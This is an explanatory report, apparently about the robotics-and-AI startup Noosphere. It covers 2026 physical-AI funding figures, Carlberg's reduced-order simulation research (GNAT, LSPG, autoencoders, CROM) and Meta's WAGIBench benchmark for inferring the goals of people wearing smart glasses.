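The largest of those three rounds went to Walden Robotics, a Massachusetts company that builds general-purpose robots. Toyota and the venture firm Deviation Capital led it at a $1.1 billion valuation, according to *Top Early-Stage Robotics Raises (2026)* (Klionsky, 2026), which also lists the startup Enigma. Axios (2026) reported a smaller round the same month for Monumental, a Dutch company that automates construction work. AlleyWatch's *The October 2026 US Venture Capital Funding Report* (2026) and ION Analytics' *Physical AI draws record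 capital as investors look beyond software* (2026) cover the other companies in the table.

| Company | Date in 2026 | Amount | Stage | Business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noosphere Labs | August | $10.25 million | Probably seed | Not disclosed |
| Monumental | July | $32 million | Series B | Construction automation |
| Enigma | By August | $71 million | Seed | Robotics |
| Dream Labs | October | $90 million | Seed | Foundation model for robots |
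| Walden Robotics | July | $300 million | Seed | General-purpose robots |
| Rhoda AI | First quarter | $450 million | Series A | Robot intelligence systems |
| Bedrock Robotics | October | $600 million | Series C | Autonomous construction equipment |
| Waymo | February | $16 billion | Late stage | Self-driving cars |

Noosphere is at the bottom of this range with Physicl, which reportedly raised $10 million, and Proception, which reportedly raised $11 million. Archetype AI reportedly raised $35 million and Veeda AI reportedly raised $90 million.

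Noosphere's $10.25 million compares with the $600 million that Physical Intelligence, which develops AI models for robots, raised in November 2025 at a post-money valuation of $5.4 billion, according to *Robotics & Physical AI VC Trends* (Javaheri, 2026), a report from the data company PitchBook. Physical Intelligence was also reportedly in talks at a valuation of about $20 billion, but a valuation isn't comparable to the amount Noosphere raised.

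### Why the market totals disagree

Crunchbase, a database of private companies, counted $47.4 billion in 521 physical AI deals in the first half of 2026. Mergermarket's total was $24.2 billion for the first quarter alone, but ION Analytics notes that this covers only North America and includes acquisitions as well as funding. Waymo's round made up about two thirds of that total.

PitchBook's total for all of 2025 was about $27.6 billion in 1,009 deals worldwide. Javaheri counts robotics and physical AI together, including surgical robots, sensors and $6.2 billion for drones. Briefs (2026), a newsletter, cites PitchBook data that put robotics funding that year at $26 billion. F-Prime's *State of Robotics 2026* (2026), a venture firm's report that also uses PitchBook data, gives a total of $20.3 billion.

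F-Prime's exclusion of rounds below $2.5 million can't explain a gap of more than $7 billion, since even a thousand such rounds would total less than $2.5 billion. F-Prime probably also defined physical AI more narrowly, which can change the total a great deal because people disagree about what the term covers.

Crunchbase's figures give a mean, or average, deal size:

$47.4 billion ÷ 521 deals ≈ $91 million

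Without Waymo:

$31.4 billion ÷ 520 deals ≈ $60 million

By this measure, Noosphere's round was about a ninth of the average, or a sixth if Waymo is excluded. But almost none of the companies raised an amount close to the average. In F-Prime's count for 2025, 29 rounds above $150 million brought in about two thirds of the money. Rounds between $2.5 million and $15 million, which would include Noosphere's, made up more than half of all rounds but brought in only about 5% of the money.

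### A typical seed round

The median is the middle value when the rounds are ordered by size, so one enormous deal hardly moves it. Using the median seed round also avoids comparing Noosphere, which is a few months old, with a company that already runs a fleet of cars.

Even among young companies, the mean round is much larger than the median. AlleyWatch counted 341 early-stage rounds by US startups in October 2026, totaling $1.98 billion. The mean was $5.8 million and the median was $2.7 million.

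PitchBook's median seed round was $3.0 million in the first half of 2026, down from $3.5 million in 2025 (Stanford, Zheng and Gao, 2026, *Venture Monitor*). The median Series A rose from $14.0 million to $19.4 million over the same period. Noosphere's $10.25 million was therefore about 3.4 times the median seed round and a little over half the median Series A.

About 360 seed rounds in the United States in 2025 were for $10 million or more, or 9% of the total, according to Crunchbase data in CryptoRank's *Seed Funding Hasn’t Stalled, But It’s Skewing Larger*. Noosphere's $10.25 million includes a converted SAFE, so the new cash may be less than $10 million.

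Seed deals also tend to be larger when leading venture firms invest. PitchBook's *Q4 2025 Emerging Tech Indicator*, which tracks a small group of these firms, found that their median seed deal was 3.3 times the overall median. Noosphere's round exceeds the overall median by about the same multiple, so its size is roughly what a founder with strong backing could expect.

Noosphere's $10.25 million would have stood out more among robotics companies a year earlier. Javaheri lists ten notable seed rounds from the last quarter of 2025, ranging from $6.2 million to $15 million, and Noosphere's would have ranked sixth. The largest went to RLWRLD, which develops AI for robots. PitchBook had a valuation for only three of the ten, so it is normal that Noosphere has not disclosed its own.

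### How long the money could last

A startup without revenue can work out how long it can operate by dividing its cash by its monthly spending. Noosphere has not published its headcount or budget, so the two illustrative cases below use invented costs. Both assume the company has the full $10.25 million to spend.

| | Small team | Larger team |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 12 | 25 |
| Yearly cost of each, including benefits | $300,000 | $350,000 |
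| Computing and other costs per month | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| Total spending per month | $350,000 | $979,000 |
| Time until the money runs out | 29 months | 10 months |

If $2 million of the total had come through the SAFE and the company had already spent it, the remaining money would last the small team just under 24 months.

The small team is the more likely plan. CED's *What Seed Looks Like Now*, advice for founders based on a report by the financial software company Carta, recommends that a startup be able to survive on its own revenue, or have a credible path to doing so, within 24 to 30 months. With the small team's computing budget, Noosphere could employ about 15 people for 24 months.

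### What the money can and can't buy

A $10.25 million round is far too small to train a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models. If an advanced AI chip rents for $3 an hour, the whole round would pay for about 3.4 million chip-hours. A cluster of 100,000 chips, smaller than those the largest developers already use, would use that up in about 34 hours, leaving nothing for salaries, data or failed attempts.

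Training a general model for robots also looks out of reach. Dream Labs, another seed-stage company, raised almost nine times as much as Noosphere to do this. Designing and mass-producing smart glasses would be similarly difficult, because a device maker has to pay for tooling, parts and safety testing before it sells anything.

Noosphere can avoid most of these costs by building on other companies' work. Stanford and colleagues point out that founders can now start from an existing foundation model instead of training their own, and that AI coding tools speed up development. With about a dozen people, the company could adapt a vision-language model to video from glasses already on sale and pay people to record themselves doing everyday tasks. It could also write simulation software, which depends more on a few specialists than on a large computing budget.

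Another option is to supply one part that bigger companies need. No company controls every layer of physical AI, and some of the investors ION Analytics interviewed see room for startups that focus on a bottleneck, such as collecting data, running models on small devices or designing the interface between people and machines. Carlberg's research would suit the last two.

Given the size of the round, Noosphere is probably not building a humanoid robot or a rival to the largest AI models, at least with this money. But it might be using the $10 million to produce a demonstration that would justify a much larger round, in which case its eventual plans could be as expensive as Walden's.

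### The case for a small early bet

The main attraction of a small round for an investor is the low price. In the earlier invented example, Noosphere's investors received a fifth of the company at a post-money valuation of $51.25 million. If later rounds halved their share to a tenth, a sale at $1.025 billion would bring them $102.5 million, ten times what they paid. Someone who invested in Walden at a $1.1 billion valuation, and whose share also halved, would need a sale at $22 billion to do as well. An investor who made ten equal investments would break even if one returned ten times its cost and the other nine returned nothing.

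Experienced researchers can also be valuable to a buyer before they have much of a product. In October 2026 PitchBook's *Robotics & Physical AI* reported on an $8.2 billion deal between the chipmaker AMD and World Labs, a startup that develops world models. Investors told PitchBook that expert teams in this field were so scarce that large companies without their own laboratories might have to buy one. Carlberg ran a team in a neighboring field at one of the few companies that had such a laboratory. But World Labs had already raised hundreds of millions of dollars, so the deal is weak evidence of what a team with $10 million might sell for.

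Tosh Kojima, of the investment bank DC Advisory, told ION Analytics that investors increasingly regard hardware as protection against competitors because it is harder to copy than software. This helps Noosphere only if it makes or depends on specialized hardware. An app that runs on another company's glasses would have little of that protection, since the maker of the glasses could build the same feature.

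### The case against

Javaheri found 21 exits by robotics companies in 2025, meaning sales or stock market listings that let investors take money out. Together they were worth about $157 million, less than 1% of what investors put into the sector that year. Buyers often keep the price of a small acquisition private, so the true total may be higher, but it was probably still small compared with the amount invested.

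Research skill doesn't guarantee a successful business. Several advanced robotics startups, including K-Scale Labs in 2025 and Cartwheel Robotics in 2026, have closed because of high development costs and a failure to find customers. Alphabet, Google's parent company, shut down its Everyday Robots division in 2023 despite its enormous research budget. Even an assistant in glasses, which requires no robot, would have to be useful enough for people to pay for it.

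Stanford and colleagues raise the broader objection that even if AI succeeds, most of the returns will go to a few companies, so investors who pay high prices across a wide field will lose money on many of their investments. Seed valuations have more than doubled since 2021, which weakens the argument that early bets are cheap. Whether the objection applies to Noosphere depends on its valuation, which is undisclosed.

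Noosphere will also probably need to raise money again. Chittum (2026) reported for Fortune, in *Series A funding has skyrocketed in 2026. Founders aren’t getting more chances*, that total Series A funding grew sharply in 2026 but founders did not get more chances to raise it. In October, three companies took 44% of all US Series A money. One of them, the AI research laboratory Flapping Airplanes, raised $1 billion.

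### The fall in AI shares

Noosphere closed its round shortly before investors became more cautious about AI. By December 1, falling AI shares had wiped out the year's gains in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and pushed the index into a correction, usually defined as a drop of at least 10% from a recent peak. Faridi (2026), in *Sharp AI Stocks Sell-Off Leads To S&P 500 Correction*, blamed the correction on the market's dependence on a small group of technology companies. Even OpenAI, one of the largest private companies, cut its fundraising target in October, according to Ma (2026), in *AI boom hits a wall on Wall Street*.

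Oura, which sells smart rings, offers the most relevant warning for a company that might make wearable technology. It had $1.21 billion in revenue over 12 months, up 74%, and was profitable. In September it planned to go public at a valuation of about $15.6 billion, but postponed the listing on the day it was due to set the price. Huxiu's *AI公司的IPO，开始集体踩刹车了* (2026) reported that the company and investors could not agree on Oura's worth. About 80% of its revenue came from hardware, which made a software company's valuation hard to justify.

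The fall shows little sign so far of having reached seed funding. AlleyWatch found that late-stage funding in the US dropped from $19.84 billion in September to $10.77 billion in October, while Series A funding rose by 72%. The median early-stage round of $2.7 million was slightly below PitchBook's $3.0 million for the first half of the year, but the two companies define the stage differently, so the gap isn't evidence of a decline. Large deals also continued. AlleyWatch's *The Weekly Notable Startup Funding Report* (2026) counted 30 notable US rounds worth $9.5 billion in the week to December 5.

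These figures could be slow to show a change, because investors often agree on a deal weeks or months before the company announces it. Seed prices may also fall for other reasons. Carta's *State of Private Markets* (2026) found that early-stage valuations were already softening in the first quarter, long before the autumn.

David Cahn, who invests in young AI companies, argues in *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage* (2026) that shares fell because spending on data centers and chips had become unsustainable, while AI itself was improving quickly. He therefore thinks the stock market's reaction is a poor guide to companies like these. His investments give him an interest in that conclusion, but the distinction is fair. A startup that rents a modest amount of computing power doesn't depend on the data center boom and might even benefit if an oversupply made chips cheaper.

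The fall doesn't reduce the money Noosphere has already raised, so the greater risk is to its next round. With the larger team described above, the company would run out of money around June 2027 and would have to start looking for investors months earlier. It could wait until 2028 with the small team.

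## Reduced-order models: making physics simulation fast

Simulation software is one product Noosphere could afford to develop, and Carlberg is best known for making simulations faster. He began this research at Stanford, before joining Sandia. Most of it concerns reduced-order models, which approximate a detailed simulation using far fewer variables.

### The full-order model

To predict the drag on a car, an engineer starts with equations for how air moves. The equations apply at every point in space, so the engineer divides the space around the car into a mesh and has a computer track the air's pressure, velocity and other properties at each mesh point. All these values together form a list of N numbers, called the state and written x. The physics then becomes a system of N equations:

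dx/dt = f(x, t)

The left side is the rate at which each number is changing, and the function f calculates that rate from the current state. In a hot metal rod, for example, f would compare the temperature at each point with the temperatures on either side. The computer uses f to advance the state by a small step in time, then repeats. This detailed simulation is called the full-order model.

N grows quickly as the mesh gets finer, because halving the distance between points in three dimensions gives eight times as many points. In *The GNAT method for nonlinear model reduction* (2012), Carlberg, Farhat and colleagues simulated air flowing past the Ahmed body, a simplified car shape that the automotive industry uses as a benchmark. Their mesh had about 2.9 million points with six unknowns at each, so N was 17,342,604.

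In simulations of this kind, the new value at each point depends on the new values at its neighbors, so the computer has to solve all N equations together at every step. The equations are also nonlinear, so it has to solve them repeatedly with better and better guesses. About 1,250 steps, covering a tenth of a second of airflow, took 13.28 hours on 512 processor cores. The computed average drag was within 1% of the experimental value, but a designer comparing 1,000 shapes would need about a year and a half on the same cores.

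### From millions of variables to a few hundred

The 17 million numbers that describe a flow rarely vary independently. Pressures at neighboring points tend to rise and fall together, and similar patterns recur. If a few hundred patterns can describe the flow, the computer only has to track how much of each is present.

Building a reduced-order model takes four steps:

1. Run the full-order model and save the state at many moments. Each saved state is a snapshot.
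2. Subtract the starting state, x₀, from every snapshot and arrange the results as the columns of a large table. A standard calculation called singular value decomposition then finds the patterns that account for most of the variation, in order of importance. Keep the first p of these patterns, called basis vectors.
3. Write the state as the starting state plus a combination of the basis vectors: x ≈ x₀ + Φq. Here Φ is a table with N rows and p columns, one column for each basis vector, and q is a list of p coefficients.
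4. Put this expression into the original equations and solve for q.

For the Ahmed body, 283 basis vectors captured 99.99% of the variation in 1,252 snapshots, as this method measures it. The reduced model therefore had 283 unknowns instead of 17 million.

The last step still leaves N equations but only p unknowns, and usually no choice of q satisfies all of them. The reduced model therefore has some error, and the two main methods differ in which error they minimize.

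### Galerkin and least-squares Petrov–Galerkin projection

Galerkin projection, the more common method, works with rates of change. The function f gives a rate of change for the whole state, which the basis vectors usually can't reproduce exactly. The method picks the closest rate that they can. If the basis vectors are perpendicular to one another and have length one, the result is a system of only p equations:

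dq/dt = Φᵀ f(x₀ + Φq, t)

Multiplying by Φᵀ, which is Φ with its rows and columns swapped, measures how much of each basis vector the change contains.

This gives the best available rate of change at each instant, but small errors can still accumulate until the simulation breaks down. Least-squares Petrov–Galerkin projection (LSPG) looks at a whole time step instead. With a simple stepping rule called backward Euler, the full-order model looks for a new state that makes the following quantity, the residual, equal to zero:

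r(x_new) = x_new − x_old − Δt × f(x_new, t_new)

Here Δt is the length of the step. The residual has N entries, and a reduced model can't make them all zero. LSPG chooses the coefficients that make the sum of their squares as small as possible:

minimize ‖r(x₀ + Φq_new)‖²

In *Galerkin v. least-squares Petrov–Galerkin projection in nonlinear model reduction*, Carlberg, Barone and Antil (2015) compared the methods on air flowing over an open cavity at 0.6 times the speed of sound. The full-order model had 1,156,896 unknowns, and the reduced models had 204, 368 or 564. Every Galerkin model eventually produced a negative pressure, which is physically impossible, and the program stopped. Many of the LSPG models stayed stable and accurate throughout. Galerkin models struggle with turbulence partly because small swirls in the air drain energy from the flow, and a small set of basis vectors tends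 to omit them.

Simulations normally become more accurate with shorter time steps, but over one stretch of the cavity flow, making the LSPG model's steps eight times longer cut its error from 1.4% to under 0.1% and its running time from 289 hours to 35.8. LSPG turns into Galerkin projection as the steps shrink toward zero, so very short steps bring back the instability. Very long steps are inaccurate too, and the best length depends on the basis vectors. Carlberg and colleagues did not automate the choice, so an engineer using the method would have had to set the step length by hand.

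### Why fewer variables are not enough

Even at 35.8 hours, the reduced-order model, with 564 unknowns, was much slower than the full-order model, which had more than a million. In a slightly different version of the cavity problem, the full-order model took 5.0 hours on the same number of cores and covered more than twice as much simulated time.

The reason is that f still has N entries. To update the reduced model's few coefficients, the computer has to rebuild the state at every mesh point, evaluate the equations everywhere and then compress the result. Linear problems are an exception, but turbulent flow is not linear. If f(x) is a fixed table of numbers A multiplied by x, the computer can calculate the much smaller table ΦᵀAΦ once, in advance, and never return to the full mesh.

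Carlberg's solution was GNAT, short for Gauss–Newton with approximated tensors. It combines LSPG with a way to evaluate the equations at only a small sample of mesh points. The principle is similar to drawing a national temperature map from a few weather stations, which is possible for someone who knows the usual weather patterns. Before the simulation, GNAT finds the common patterns in the residual as well as those in the state. It then repeats three operations at each time step:

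1. It computes the residual at the sample points.
2. It finds the combination of residual patterns that best fits those values, which gives an estimate of the residual everywhere else.
3. It adjusts the coefficients q to make the estimated residual smaller.

The amount of computation these operations require does not depend on N. Because the choice of sample points matters, an algorithm picks them before the simulation. At each step, it adds the point where the patterns chosen so far fit worst.

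For the Ahmed body, GNAT used 378 sample points, mostly in the disturbed air behind the car and its supports. Evaluating the equations there also required values from nearby points, but the simulation still used only 0.59% of the original mesh. It took 3.88 hours on four cores. Its drag differed from the full-order model's by an average of 0.68% of the range over which the drag varied.

That was 438 times less computing, measured in core-hours (the number of cores multiplied by the hours they run). But it finished only 3.4 times faster, because the full-order model ran on 512 cores. Using 12 cores for GNAT cut the time to 1.94 hours, but 16 were slightly slower because there was too little work to divide among them. The reduction in core-hours would matter most to a company testing hundreds of designs, while someone waiting for a single answer would care about the shorter running time.

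Carlberg and colleagues also tried three other sampling methods on the same flow. Two became unstable after a few time steps and the third stopped making progress, so sampling alone does not explain GNAT's success.

However, the Ahmed body test used the same car shape and air speed as the snapshots, so it showed only that GNAT could reproduce a known result with less computation. The evidence that GNAT can handle new conditions comes from a much smaller problem, a shock wave moving along a line, with 4,000 unknowns. After training on three combinations of settings, GNAT simulated a fourth 1,167 times as fast as the full-order model, with an error of 1.26%. Neither test covered new conditions in a simulation of industrial size.

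### The moving pulse

Combining fixed patterns works badly when a sharp feature travels. Suppose a pulse one point wide moves along an initially empty line of 100 mesh points. At any moment after the pulse appears, one entry of the state is 1 and the other 99 are 0.

One number, the pulse's position, describes this state completely. But a reduced model of the kind described so far can only add basis vectors together in different amounts. Averaging a pulse at point 10 and a pulse at point 30 gives two half-height pulses, not one at point 20. The snapshots don't overlap at all, so none of them helps to represent any other. With the best possible choice of p basis vectors, the typical error over all positions is:

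root-mean-square error = √(1 − p/100)

With 50 basis vectors the error is 71%, and with 99 it is still 10%. A wider pulse would need fewer vectors, because its snapshots overlap. But shock waves and flame fronts cause the same difficulty because they are narrow and they move.

Mathematicians measure this limit with the Kolmogorov n-width, the worst-case error that remains with the best possible choice of n basis vectors. As n grows, this error falls quickly in problems where something spreads out smoothly, such as heat in a rod, but slowly in problems where something travels. In those problems, even the best basis needs many vectors to be accurate.

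### The autoencoder method

Lee and Carlberg (2018), in *Model reduction of dynamical systems on nonlinear manifolds using deep convolutional autoencoders*, replaced the fixed patterns with a neural network. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a small number of values. Its first half, the encoder, compresses the state into those values, and its second half, the decoder, rebuilds the state from them. The approximation becomes:

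x ≈ x_ref + g(q)

Here x_ref is a fixed reference state and g is the decoder. For the moving pulse, q could be a single number, the position, and g could return the pulse at that position. Combinations of basis vectors form a flat space, like a sheet of paper but with more dimensions. A decoder can produce a curved space, which follows the simulation's actual behavior more closely. The network needs only the snapshots that the older method uses.

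As in LSPG, the computer looks for the values of q that come closest to satisfying the original equations at each time step. The autoencoder determines which states the computer can consider, but it does not predict what happens next.

Lee and Carlberg tested the method on a shock moving along a line and on a hydrogen flame in a two-dimensional channel. Each simulation had two adjustable settings, so three numbers (the two settings and the time) were in principle enough to identify any state.

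| | Moving shock | Hydrogen flame |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowns in the full-order model | 256 | 8,192 |
| Training simulations | 80 | 64 |
| Unknowns in each reduced model | 5 | 3 |
| Error with basis vectors | Near 10% | Over 40% |
| Error with the autoencoder | About 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

The shock results are especially convincing because Lee and Carlberg also calculated the lowest error any set of basis vectors could have achieved. Even the best 50 vectors would have left an error above 0.1%. Just five training simulations were enough to keep the autoencoder's error below 1% in the more accurate version of the method.

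The flame results favor the autoencoder models a little less clearly. With ten unknowns, the best possible basis vectors could represent the flame slightly better than the autoencoder models did, though both errors were already below 0.1%. The autoencoders' advantage is therefore greatest when the model has to be very small.

The 2018 method was more accurate but did not yet make simulations faster. The computer still evaluated the equations at every mesh point, and Lee and Carlberg left the time-saving step of sampling only some of the points to future work. Training the network also took much more computation than finding basis vectors and required more design choices. Both test problems were tiny compared with simulating the flow around a car.

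### CROM: a model without a fixed mesh

The autoencoder's decoder produces a value for every mesh point at once, so a finer mesh requires a larger network. A different kind of mesh may require a new design. CROM, short for continuous reduced-order modeling, removes this dependence. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *CROM*, trained a network that takes a position in space as one of its inputs:

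field value at a position ≈ g(position, q)

The "field" is whatever the simulation tracks, such as temperature or how far a piece of rubber has moved. To find its value at a point, the computer gives the network the point's position and the current q. The network isn't tied to a particular mesh, so it can learn from simulations that used different meshes and return values between their points. Carlberg was one of the paper's nine authors, and most of the others were at Columbia University or the University of Toronto.

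To advance a simulation, CROM first uses the network to compute the field's values, and how they vary, at a small set of sample points. It then uses the original physical equations to move those values forward in time. Finally, it searches for the new q whose field best matches the updated values.

In the main test, CROM simulated a soft body being stretched and sheared. The full-order model had 66,608 mesh points, and CROM evaluated the equations at 40. It ran 41 to 109 times faster, depending on the hardware, with an error of 1.46%. An older method that used basis vectors had an error of 5.76% with the same number of variables, used 26 times as much memory and made the body swell unrealistically.

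A simple way to speed up a simulation is to use a coarser mesh. Chen and colleagues tried this, but a mesh coarse enough to run about as fast as CROM gave a much worse result. CROM's speed-up therefore didn't come merely from the original mesh being needlessly fine.

CROM can also change the mesh while a simulation is running. In a test with a falling block, it used eight mesh points while the block fell and 2,065 when the block hit something and deformed. The stage that applies the physical equations ran 35 to 48 times faster than in methods that must keep the fine mesh throughout. That comparison left out the other stages, so the whole simulation would have sped up by less.

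CROM was more accurate than Lee and Carlberg's autoencoder on moving waves and shocks, and it used a twelfth of the memory on the shock problem. It also combined a neural network with GNAT's idea of sampling, which gave it the speed the autoencoder method had lacked. Low memory use helps on portable devices, but the speed tests used desktop and data center processors.

### Where reduced models fail

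All these models depend on their training simulations. Chen and colleagues state that CROM can represent only the kinds of solution it learned from its training data, so it does not extend to arbitrary new scenarios.

On the Ahmed body, for example, air that separates from the surface rejoins it when the slope at the back of the car is below about 30 degrees. Above that angle the air stays separated, and the drag changes abruptly. The GNAT test used a slope of 20 degrees. A model built only from snapshots of gentle slopes would have no patterns for flow that stays separated, so at 35 degrees it could give a designer a smooth, plausible but wrong answer.

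The published tests mostly don't cover this situation. In GNAT's moving-shock test and both autoencoder tests, the new settings lay between the lowest and highest values used in training. These are fair tests of how well a model fills gaps between known cases, which is often what an engineer needs, but they are weak evidence of how it would handle cases unlike those in its training. CROM accurately predicted one flow well beyond the time covered by its training, but that flow had settled into a repeating cycle, which made it easier to predict.

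Because reduced models keep the original equations, a computer can check an answer by measuring how far it is from satisfying them, a quantity called the residual. A large residual may mean the model is being used in conditions unlike those it was built from. Carlberg and his co-authors also derived mathematical limits on the error, some of which use the residual. Those limits can grow exponentially with the length of the simulation, so over long periods they may be too loose to be useful. GNAT computes the residual only at the sample points, so its check is weaker than a full one.

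The reported speed-ups don't count the time and money spent collecting snapshots and training the reduced model. If preparing a GNAT model took as much computing time as ten full simulations, and each later run took 1/438 of the computing time of one, the model would start saving time overall on the eleventh run. Reduced models therefore best suit customers who simulate many versions of the same thing, such as an aircraft maker adjusting a wing.

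### Learned simulators since 2025

Some simulators use a trained network instead of equations to predict the next state. Researchers built simulators like this for fluids and other materials well before 2025, but usually for a narrow set of physical systems. The world models of 2025 and 2026 are much broader. NVIDIA's Cosmos models, for example, learn from video of many kinds of scenes.

This breadth weakens the case for reduced-order models in some markets. For a developer who wants a robot to practice folding laundry, a learned model that produces varied and plausible scenes may be enough, without finding an equation for each fabric and running hundreds of detailed simulations. A learned model may also work for a cluttered kitchen, for which nobody could write down all the equations.

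Reduced-order models remain attractive where the equations are known and the customer needs accurate numbers, for example to certify a brake or choose the shape of a wing. A video model might show smoke curling convincingly around a car while getting the drag wrong by 20%. It also has no residual to check, because it isn't built on the equations.

AI may even increase the demand for reduced-order models. A system like Physical Superintelligence's AI physicists could propose thousands of cooling designs for a data center, and testing each one with a full-order model would be slow. The time spent preparing a reduced model is easiest to recover when running many similar simulations.

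The compact list of numbers in LeCun's preferred world models plays much the same role as q in a reduced-order model. The main difference is that the world model computes the next list with a trained network instead of a physical equation. Carlberg's experience with compact descriptions would therefore be useful to a company building world models, even if the company never simulated a fluid.

### Uses in headsets and glasses

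None of the four papers on these methods demonstrates a use in a wearable or mixed-reality device. Their tests involve cars, cavities, flames and soft materials. The earlier papers give engineering reasons for speed, such as controlling a system as it runs, improving a design or checking how uncertain a prediction is. The funding suggests similar customers. Toyota's motor sports division and the US Army helped fund the GNAT research, while Meta and SideFX, a maker of visual effects software, supported CROM.

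Meta's support and Carlberg's job there suggest that the company saw some use for fast simulation in its devices, but neither his 2023 biography nor GeekWire's account of his team mentions a product that used it. The possibilities below are conjecture.

The most direct would be virtual objects that behave realistically. Someone wearing a mixed-reality headset might squeeze a virtual cushion and expect it to bulge at once. A headset that shows 90 frames a second has about 11 milliseconds to prepare each frame, and it needs most of that time for other work. CROM's soft-body test is close to this problem, but a 109-fold speed-up does not guarantee an instant response. If the full simulation took an hour to compute one second of motion, CROM would still take 33 seconds. The developer would also have to predict how people might poke, twist or drop the cushion and include those actions in the training.

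Fast simulation could also help engineers design the smart glasses themselves. The glasses have to shed heat from a processor that sits against the wearer's head, and a manufacturer might test hundreds of frame shapes and battery positions. The published methods fit this problem better than the virtual cushion because the equations for heat are well understood, the designs resemble one another, and the calculation can run on an ordinary computer instead of the glasses. An engineering software company could sell such a tool to makers of many other products.

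An assistant that predicts what will happen in front of its wearer is the hardest case. Suppose the glasses are meant to warn that a shelf will sag under a row of books. A reduced-order model could calculate the sag quickly, but it would need the stiffness of the wood, the weight of the books and the strength of the brackets, none of which a camera can measure directly. A bad guess about the wood could cause far more error than the roughly 1% that the reduced model adds. A vision-language model trained on many pictures of overloaded shelves might give an equally useful warning without solving any equations.

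## Goal inference: working out what a wearer wants

Goal inference means working out from context what help someone wants, without being told. Almost anyone near an overloaded shelf would want a warning that it is about to collapse, but the value of most other help depends on what the person is trying to do. WAGIBench, the benchmark Carlberg helped create at Meta, measures how well vision-language models infer goals. Of his published research, it is the closest to a product that a wearer would use directly.

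### How it differs from similar tasks

Suppose someone baking bread picks up an empty flour bag while wearing glasses with a camera. An AI model could use the video in several ways:

- **Question answering.** The wearer asks how much flour they used, and the model finds the answer.
- **Activity recognition.** The model labels the scene "baking bread".
- **Next-action prediction.** The model forecasts that the wearer will throw the bag away.
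- **Goal inference.** The model proposes adding flour to the shopping list.

Researchers had tests for some of these tasks well before WAGIBench. Ego4D, a large collection of egocentric video (filmed from the wearer's point of view), came with tasks for forecasting and for finding the moment in past video that answers a question (Facebook AI, 2021).

A person who asks a question tells the system what they want. Activity recognition and next-action prediction don't need a question, but their output can be accurate without being useful. For example, a baker doesn't need to be told that they are baking. Goal inference is also harder to check than next-action prediction. A few more seconds of video will show whether the baker threw the bag away, but may never show whether they would have liked a reminder to buy flour.

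Planning comes after goal inference. The earlier example of a bicycle repair took the wearer's goal, a working bicycle, as given. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence*, a survey of the field by Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), puts "intent reasoning" first, followed by planning and action. In the survey, intent reasoning also includes judging whether the wearer wants help at all. WAGIBench leaves that judgment out and assumes that the wearer has started the interaction.

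WAGIBench also uses "goal" narrowly, to mean something a phone could do to help the wearer, rather than the wearer's larger aim, such as the baker's loaf of bread. *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) sorts these actions into nine types, including searching the web, setting a timer, sending a message, saving a note and switching on a light.

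### How Meta built WAGIBench

Because ordinary video doesn't show what help the wearer wanted, Veerabadran and colleagues decided on the goals first and had people act them out. They wrote 165 scripts based on popular phone apps and everyday places such as kitchens, offices and gyms, and an AI model helped with the final versions. In one script, the participant puts an object in a recycling bin and has a different kind ready to recycle next. The correct answer, called the reference goal, is to look up whether the second object is recyclable. Participants chose the object themselves, so the exact answer varied between recordings.

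The team recruited 348 people, who wore Meta's Aria research glasses and followed the scripts, producing 3,477 usable recordings. Three reviewers checked each video for quality and marked the relevant part. Of the original 264 hours of footage, 155 passed an initial quality review. Trimming the videos to the marked parts left 29 hours, or about 30 seconds per recording.

Each recording comes with four kinds of context:

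| Context | What the models received | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | 32 still frames in most cases | The glasses' camera |
| Audio | A transcript of any speech | Speech recognition software |
| App data | Calendar, messages, notes, searches, videos, maps and music | Invented by an AI model |
| History | Text summaries of up to five other recordings, with the goal of each | The same participant's recordings |

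Usually only some of this context is relevant, as in real life. The app data contains a useful clue in about a quarter of the recordings, and the history in about 15%. The rest is included as a distraction that a model has to ignore.

### An example from script to score

One of the scripts is about taxes, and a recording of it went through these steps:

1. The participant works down a to-do list, crossing off jobs, until they reach "file taxes". The reference goal is a web search for how to file taxes.
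2. In this recording the participant talks while doing it. The transcript ends with "I'm not sure how to file my taxes."
3. A prompt asks the model what the wearer might want to do on their phone. The model has to pick one type of action and fill in the details.
4. With only the video frames, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B suggested a playlist of relaxing music. With the transcript as well, it suggested searching for "how to file taxes".
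5. A second AI model, the judge, compared each answer with the reference goal and the clues in the script. It gave the playlist 0 and the search 1.

The judge can also give 0.5 for an answer of borderline relevance. For instance, a model got 0.5 for proposing to add bread and milk to the grocery list when a kitchen was running low on bread.

The playlist was a plausible answer, since many people like music while they do chores. The judge may accept answers that differ from the reference goal, but it still has to rate how useful each would be to a person who was following a script.

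### The multiple-choice test

Veerabadran and colleagues tested the models in two ways. In the simpler test, a model picks one of four possible goals, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

The wrong options are reference goals from other recordings. The team chose them by how similar they are to the right answer, measured with software that turns each goal into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The easier questions take their wrong options from the 80% of goals least similar to the right one, and the harder questions take them from between the 95th and 99th percentiles of similarity. If the right answer is to search for how to train a dog to sit, an easy wrong option is a guided meditation, and a hard one is a search for uplifting dog videos.

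People were right on 97% of the easier questions and the best model on 91%. On the harder questions, people scored 93% and the best model 84%.

Those scores come from a selected subset of 584 recordings. The team kept only recordings on which the reviewers agreed closely and in which sight and sound were enough to find the answer, because people struggled to read the long app data and histories in the testing tool. The 93% is a score on unusually clear cases. Nobody measured how well people do when they need a clue from somewhere else, such as a calendar.

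The conditions also favored people, who could play the video with sound, while the models had still frames and a transcript from a basic version of the speech recognition program Whisper. In one recording, a man says he is looking for his keys, but the transcript is empty, and the model's answer was irrelevant. Stanford AIMS Lab's *WAGIBench*, which publishes the results item by item, includes a recording about lost keys that none of its eight models solved. If it is the same recording, the models failed the hardest item in the sample mostly because the speech recognition failed.

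Other flaws in the benchmark understated how well people did. In one video someone draws a vase, and the options include searching for drawing tutorials and searching for images of vases and flowers. Everyone in the human test chose the tutorials, a sensible answer that the benchmark counts as wrong. The models averaged 75% on that question. Some of the 7% that people missed on the harder questions must come from flaws like this, so it would not be reasonable to expect a perfect score from a model either.

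### What a score of 0.55 means

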